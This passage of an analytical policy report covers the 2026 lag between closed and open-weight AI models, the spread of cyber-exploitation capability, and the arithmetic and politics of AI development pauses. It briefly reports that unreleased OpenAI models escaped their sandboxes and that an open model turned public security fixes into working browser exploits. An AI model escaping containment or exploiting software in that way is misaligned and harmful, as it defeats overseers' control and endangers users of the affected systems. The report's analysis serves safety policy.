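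Whether the frontier keeps moving matters a great deal for uses that keep benefiting from more capability, such as delegating ever longer projects to a model. Lambert describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If a paradigm ran out completely, closed models would stop adding new tasks and open-weight models could catch up on the existing ones. If returns only diminished, a leader that could afford to keep scaling would still have capabilities that open-weight models lacked.

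The threshold case is different because most of the harm may become possible as soon as a model is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability and automating a phishing campaign. Once an open-weight model can do these things, it matters less that a closed model can do them better.

Suppose the leader has just crossed such a threshold and the best open-weight model is 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, the average gap in early 2026:

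| Progress after the leader crosses the threshold | Time until an open-weight model crosses it | Leader's score gap by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 14 points a year | 7 months | 8 points |
| The leader speeds up to 28 points a year, open-weight models stay at 14 | 7 months | 16 points |
| The leader stops, open-weight models stay at 14 | 7 months | 0 points |
| Both slow to 7 points a year | 14 months | 8 points |
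| Both slow to 2 points a year | 4 years | 8 points |

In the second row the leader doubles its lead, but the dangerous capability spreads just as quickly. When it spreads depends on how far open-weight models are from that capability and how fast they improve. The leader's pace matters only indirectly, for example because followers can distill better answers from a stronger model.

Exhaustion can therefore give defenders more time, but it prevents a capability from spreading only if open-weight progress stops or if the frontier levels off before any model crosses the threshold. It makes no difference to a capability that open-weight models already have.

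Real dangers often fit more than one case. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the number of targets an attacker can reach, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no upper limit. An open-weight model might be enough to break into a neglected office network, while breaking into a well-defended bank would take a stronger model.

### Cybersecurity during the lag

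Anthropic used the lag to help defenders in 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. One participant was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of the model. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

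The head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives results from Z.ai's own tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent to Claude Mythos 5's 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78.0. The open-weight model had caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them.

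That was enough to attack some widely used software. Software makers often publish a security fix before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this delay. It produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

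The Firefox result is worrying because Mozilla had used its preparation time well, yet fixing hundreds of old flaws didn't protect users from attacks based on new fixes. But the $1,000 figure understates what a first attacker would pay, since the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary work. Mozilla has also since fixed a flaw they reported, which should make similar attacks harder.

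The test suggests that finding more flaws helps only if the fixes reach users quickly. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, and to ship fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but even that may be too slow.

Many organisations are much slower than that. The security experts in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect a gap of two to three years between attackers starting to automate and defenders seeing the benefits. A lag of four to seven months covers less than a third of that period. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders of new software, but notes that many older products, such as internet-connected devices, have no security team and sometimes can't be updated. For those devices, a longer lag delays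 the danger but doesn't help anyone fix the software.

Some evidence from the summer suggested that the alarm was exaggerated, but it was soon out of date. In July, American and British government institutes found that Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. CAISI gave Kimi K3 an overall ExploitBench score of 32 percent, and GLM-5.3 reached 54.4 percent on Z.ai's tests a few weeks later. By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 on its newer cyber ranges.

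### Whether developers keep releasing weights

Capabilities can spread this way as long as one strong developer publishes its weights. Without Chinese open-weight models, the lag on Raschka's index on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93, because the best remaining open-weight model would have been Amazon's Ergo. The later effect of a Chinese ban is harder to predict, because American developers also learn from Chinese open models.

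Developers often change their minds about releasing weights. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta seemed to be retreating from that strategy, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its next models. Zuckerberg promoted openness again in August (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In September, Meta wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

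Meta then released Muse Spark Open in October, under a licence that limits commercial use. It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. Alibaba, another Chinese company, has instead moved towards closed releases.

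If more developers follow Meta and publish only their second-best model, the open-weight lag will depend partly on how long they choose to hold back their best one. The exhaustion of a paradigm could then bring developers closer together without bringing open-weight models closer to the frontier. But a company whose best model is no better than its rivals' has less to lose by releasing its weights.

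Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that revenue will determine who can afford to stay close to the frontier. Many companies and governments want open models, but supply depends on whether publishing them can support a business, and only revenue attracts further investment. Lambert expects new ways of funding open models to emerge as customers become uneasy about depending on one company for AI. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for many users, so a government could pay for the training and let others run the model.

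If exhaustion of the paradigm made investors lose confidence in AI, the open-weight developers that survived might be those with other sources of income, such as Meta and Alibaba. Both companies have hesitated over releasing their models' weights.

### Chinese and American policy in 2026

China's government has encouraged open models without promising to allow all of them. In July, analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that regulation might soon change. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and also for security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

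In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models and agents. Days later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring the technology or running it on servers overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could shut off the supply, not a decision to do so.

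If China allowed foreign access only through online services, its best models would be just as close to the American frontier, but people outside China could no longer download them.

DeepSeek introduced its own restrictions on 3 December. It now requires separate approval before publishing the weights of a model it has approved for online use. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. This comparison makes sense because releasing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already public. But one reckless release by another company could make the next release look acceptable.

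American policy has concentrated on closed models. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some of them but so far doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI tests open-weight models, including Chinese ones, but can't recall a model if the results are alarming.

### Choices for slowing or accepting the spread

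Giving defenders early access has the fewest opponents, although some people doubt it achieves much. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Anthropic's model irrelevant. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. "Moot" seems too strong, given how many vulnerabilities defenders found before GLM-5.3 arrived, but early access mainly helps organisations that can act on what they find.

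A second option is to stop developers from publishing models above a danger threshold. Z.ai tried a mild version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access only to selected security partners. It planned to publish the weights after about two weeks of testing. That is enough time to find serious problems in a model, but not to fix vulnerable software around the world.

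A release threshold also has to account for the possibility that a model that passes a safety test on release day may become dangerous after someone else trains it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, although few outsiders had the training tasks or compute to achieve the same improvement.

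Lambert considers bans on open models impossible to enforce, because if the United States prohibited them above some level of compute, another country would eventually train and publish one, and Americans would use it with less oversight. This is a good reason to doubt that a national ban would last, but delay could still help. If only a few developers can reach a threshold, persuading all of them to wait six months would give defenders that much more time. The agreement would become harder to maintain as more developers reached the threshold.

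Chip controls slow the training of new models but do little about models that are already public. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that these controls can preserve a lasting gap on measures without a ceiling. Where a capability has a ceiling or a threshold, controls only delay a restricted country whose hardware and algorithms keep improving. They are also poorly suited to stopping an attacker who needs only $1,000 of rented computing, though they could still limit how many attacks a country can run at once.

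The remaining option is to accept the spread because of its benefits. AISI notes that open-weight models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular job and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Safety researchers also need the weights for some of their work. Lambert thinks governments will increasingly see open models as a way to keep one or a few companies from controlling very powerful AI.

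Open models can help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than their targets, and that a hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

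Which of them is right probably depends on the target. A company with a good security team can use an open model immediately, and it may not have been able to get access to the best closed one. A hospital with old equipment faces the same attackers but can't make much use of the model.

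## What a lead allows a developer or country that pauses alone

A developer that is ahead of everyone else can stop improving its models for a while before anyone overtakes it. Some people who worry about AI safety therefore think the leader can use that time to stop or slow down, work on making its models safe, and resume when it is ready. Others object that a unilateral pause, in which one developer or country slows down while its rivals continue, soon lets a rival overtake it. A lead here means the time lag unless stated otherwise.

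### Spending a lead on safety

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes using the American lead to open negotiations with China. AI research and development would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, development would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", so a longer lead would allow slower development. Lifland doesn't expect the lead to be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

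Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down without stopping. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that researchers can learn far more from today's models. By this reasoning, the value of a month's pause depends on which models the developer has to study during it.

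Even one year is longer than the leads that researchers measured in 2026. Amodei therefore relies on companies in democratic countries slowing down together and on export controls to hold China back.

Amodei agrees with the critics about stopping altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that domestic rivals would be enough to defeat a slowdown: "I'm not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down." In September, Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, which is much easier than carrying one out.

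A developer also has to build a lead before it can use one. Amodei believes that a leader has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, since Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself and could influence their practices from second place. His objection is a good one where rivals copy quickly. If a company gains four months on its rivals but brings the whole field forward by three, using the entire lead for safety leaves the world only a month better off.

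### How long a pause can last

The arithmetic that follows is illustrative. Suppose the leader is T months ahead. It slows to a fraction p of its old pace, or stops (p = 0), while the follower moves at a fraction r of that same old pace. The follower draws level after

T / (r − p) months

as long as r is greater than p. With a lead of four months:

| Leader's new pace | Follower's pace | Follower draws level after | Delay to the leader's own progress by then |
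|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Leader's old pace | 4 months | 4 months |
| Stopped | Half the old pace | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half the old pace | Leader's old pace | 8 months | 4 months |
| Half the old pace | Three-quarters of the old pace | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half the old pace | Half the old pace | Never | No limit |

If the follower continues at full speed, the leader can delay its own progress by at most four months, whether it stops completely or slows to half pace. It can delay longer only if the follower slows down too.

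The follower may well slow down, because some of its progress comes from copying. Suppose a share c of its progress comes from the leader's work and the rest from its own research. The follower copies the easiest things first, so the copied part shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. It then draws level after

(T / c) × ln(1 / (1 − c)) months

For a leader that starts four months ahead and stops for a year, this gives:

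| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Follower draws level after | Follower's lead after a year, in months of the leader's old progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 3.2 |
| 75% | 7.4 months | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 0.2 |

How much the follower relies on copying only modestly affects when it catches up, unless the share is very high, because it still has four months of the leader's work to learn from. Reliance on copying matters much more afterwards, because once the two are level there is nothing left to copy, and a follower that depended on copying can barely move ahead.

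All this assumes that the leader is the only developer worth copying. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google, so they would hardly slow down. If every American laboratory paused, Chinese developers might slow down a good deal, especially those that rely on distillation. The leaders could slow them further by keeping their newest models private before the pause.

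Exhaustion of the paradigm can also slow the follower. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lead is about 4.7 points. A follower that can manage only 7 points a year needs eight months to close that gap. But if the leader would also have slowed to 7 points a year, each month it waits holds back only about 0.6 points of progress, instead of 1.2. The pause still helps with safety work that takes a fixed number of months. A plateau may make such work more useful, because the next model is likely to resemble the one researchers are studying.

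If progress becomes difficult only at the leader's level, though, the follower still arrives in four months.

### Which rival counts

The length of a possible pause also depends on who is pausing:

| Who pauses | Rival that ends the lead | Lead in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading laboratory | The next laboratory | Days to weeks |
| The United States | The best Chinese developer | About two to six months |
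| All developers of closed models | The best open-weight model | About three months on a broad index, four to seven in cybersecurity |

In November, OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's record within eight days. If Anthropic had paused on the day of its release, it would have delayed the public frontier by about a week at most. With a longer pause, Anthropic would have lost its position without holding back the world's most capable model, though it could still have produced safety research for others to use.

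A country can pause for longer than a single developer can before losing its lead, but its government has to stop all of its leading developers at once. If it stops only the one in front, the others keep working and one of them takes over the country's lead.

If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals, a pause stops helping once an open-weight model has that capability.

A laboratory also can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it doesn't know how long it could safely stop.

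### Pauses that developers tried in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training more than once. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), and had moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again in late September after another escape.

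OpenAI didn't visibly fall behind. Its best models were roughly level with Anthropic's in both late October and November. This is the closest thing to a test of a unilateral pause, and the result is mildly encouraging. But the company kept doing other research, and a pause in training may take months to affect the models customers can buy.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until developers agree on safety standards, according to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

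Anthropic announced two steps of its own on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the steps to cost it much.

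The 14-day wait is a smaller version of a rule that Amodei wants to see in law. The rule would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could keep improving its models by other means during the wait.

Lifland estimates how much such measures would delay later milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress.

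| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The delay to white-collar automation is longer than the wait, presumably because each new model arrives late and the company then waits again before using it to build the next. Even the two-week delay is longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November. If Lifland's estimates are right, a company that adopted the 14-day wait alone could therefore fall behind rivals that used their new models immediately.

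Some critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If there are six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, as Häggström supposes, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

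### Promises that depend on rivals

The laboratories' safety policies allow for the possibility that rivals will not stop. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training stronger models if its safeguards weren't ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

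OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, and it must announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Such conditions make sense for a company that would achieve nothing by stopping alone, but they weaken the promises when leads are short. If Anthropic will hold back only while it is ahead, and its lead lasts about a week, it may never have to hold back for long. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept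 Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that a promise to slow down only if every other frontier laboratory verifiably does so is "a pledge that never has to be kept". The steps Anthropic took in November partly answer this criticism, since it didn't wait for anyone else, but they are much smaller than a pause.

### Slowing down together

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to coordinate later and didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They also cited "intense competitive pressure not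 to unilaterally slow", which is the problem that short leads create.

Amodei's legislative outline followed in November. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A leader that paused alone would reduce competition at the frontier if only one rival was close behind, but would hardly affect it if several were.

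David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He added that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Karpf (2026) had already noted in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company asking for a slower race was the one winning it.

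Sacks's point about small models is a weak objection to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. It is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier. Audits and evaluators would take a larger share of that company's budget than of Anthropic's, so they might slow it more and Anthropic's lead might grow. That effect makes Amodei's plan commercially convenient, but it could also make the plan safer, because any rule that slows followers gives the leader more time for safety work.

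Agreements between companies also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

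Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. If courts accept that distinction and the government grants no waiver, private developers will be free to pause only on their own, the kind of pause that their short leads make most damaging to them. Legislation would avoid the problem, but President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the White House accord that followed as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

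### Jumping ahead after a pause

Another objection is that a pause only postpones progress, which then arrives all at once. While training is paused, chipmakers keep producing better chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the developer resumes, it can train a much stronger model than its last one, leaving people less time to adapt than a series of smaller steps would have. People often call the computing power left unused during the pause a "compute overhang".

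The size of the jump depends on what the leader accumulates during the pause. At the growth rates used earlier, a leader's chips and spending multiply its effective compute by 5 each year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Suppose that a leader four months ahead stops training for six months while its follower advances at the leader's old pace. Suppose also that the usual gain of 14 index points a year comes entirely from effective compute, and that the new training run takes no time. These figures are also illustrative.

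| What accumulates during the pause | Effective compute on resuming | Jump in the leader's score | Leader's position after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 3.7 times | 7 points | 4 months ahead |
| Chips only | 2.2 times | 4.3 points | 1.7 months ahead |
| Algorithms only | 1.7 times | 2.7 points | 0.3 months ahead |
| Neither | Unchanged | None | 2 months behind |

The table shows a tension between two common objections to pausing: that it gains no lasting delay, and that it gives up the developer's lead. A developer that makes up all the lost ground gains no lasting delay but doesn't lose the race, while one that can't make it up loses its lead but achieves a real delay. The first objection is most persuasive for a brief halt to training, and the second for a long halt to all research.

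Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay is close to the top row. Because the company's other research continues, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but still prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research because the estimated delay is so short. With less compute for experiments, researchers would have fewer tested methods ready when large training runs resumed.

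Researchers can't test every idea without large runs, since some methods that work well on small models fail on big ones. A developer that resumes can increase compute in stages and test the model at each stage, although a rival that has just overtaken it would make that harder. During the pause, a developer short of capacity could use spare training chips to serve customers, but it would have to take them back to increase training compute when it resumed. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity.

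A developer may also buy fewer chips during a long pause, because it has less reason to pay for hardware it can't use for training. The same stock of chips also produces a smaller jump if the paradigm is close to exhaustion. If returns to effective compute were half as large, the 7-point jump in the top row would be 3.5 points.
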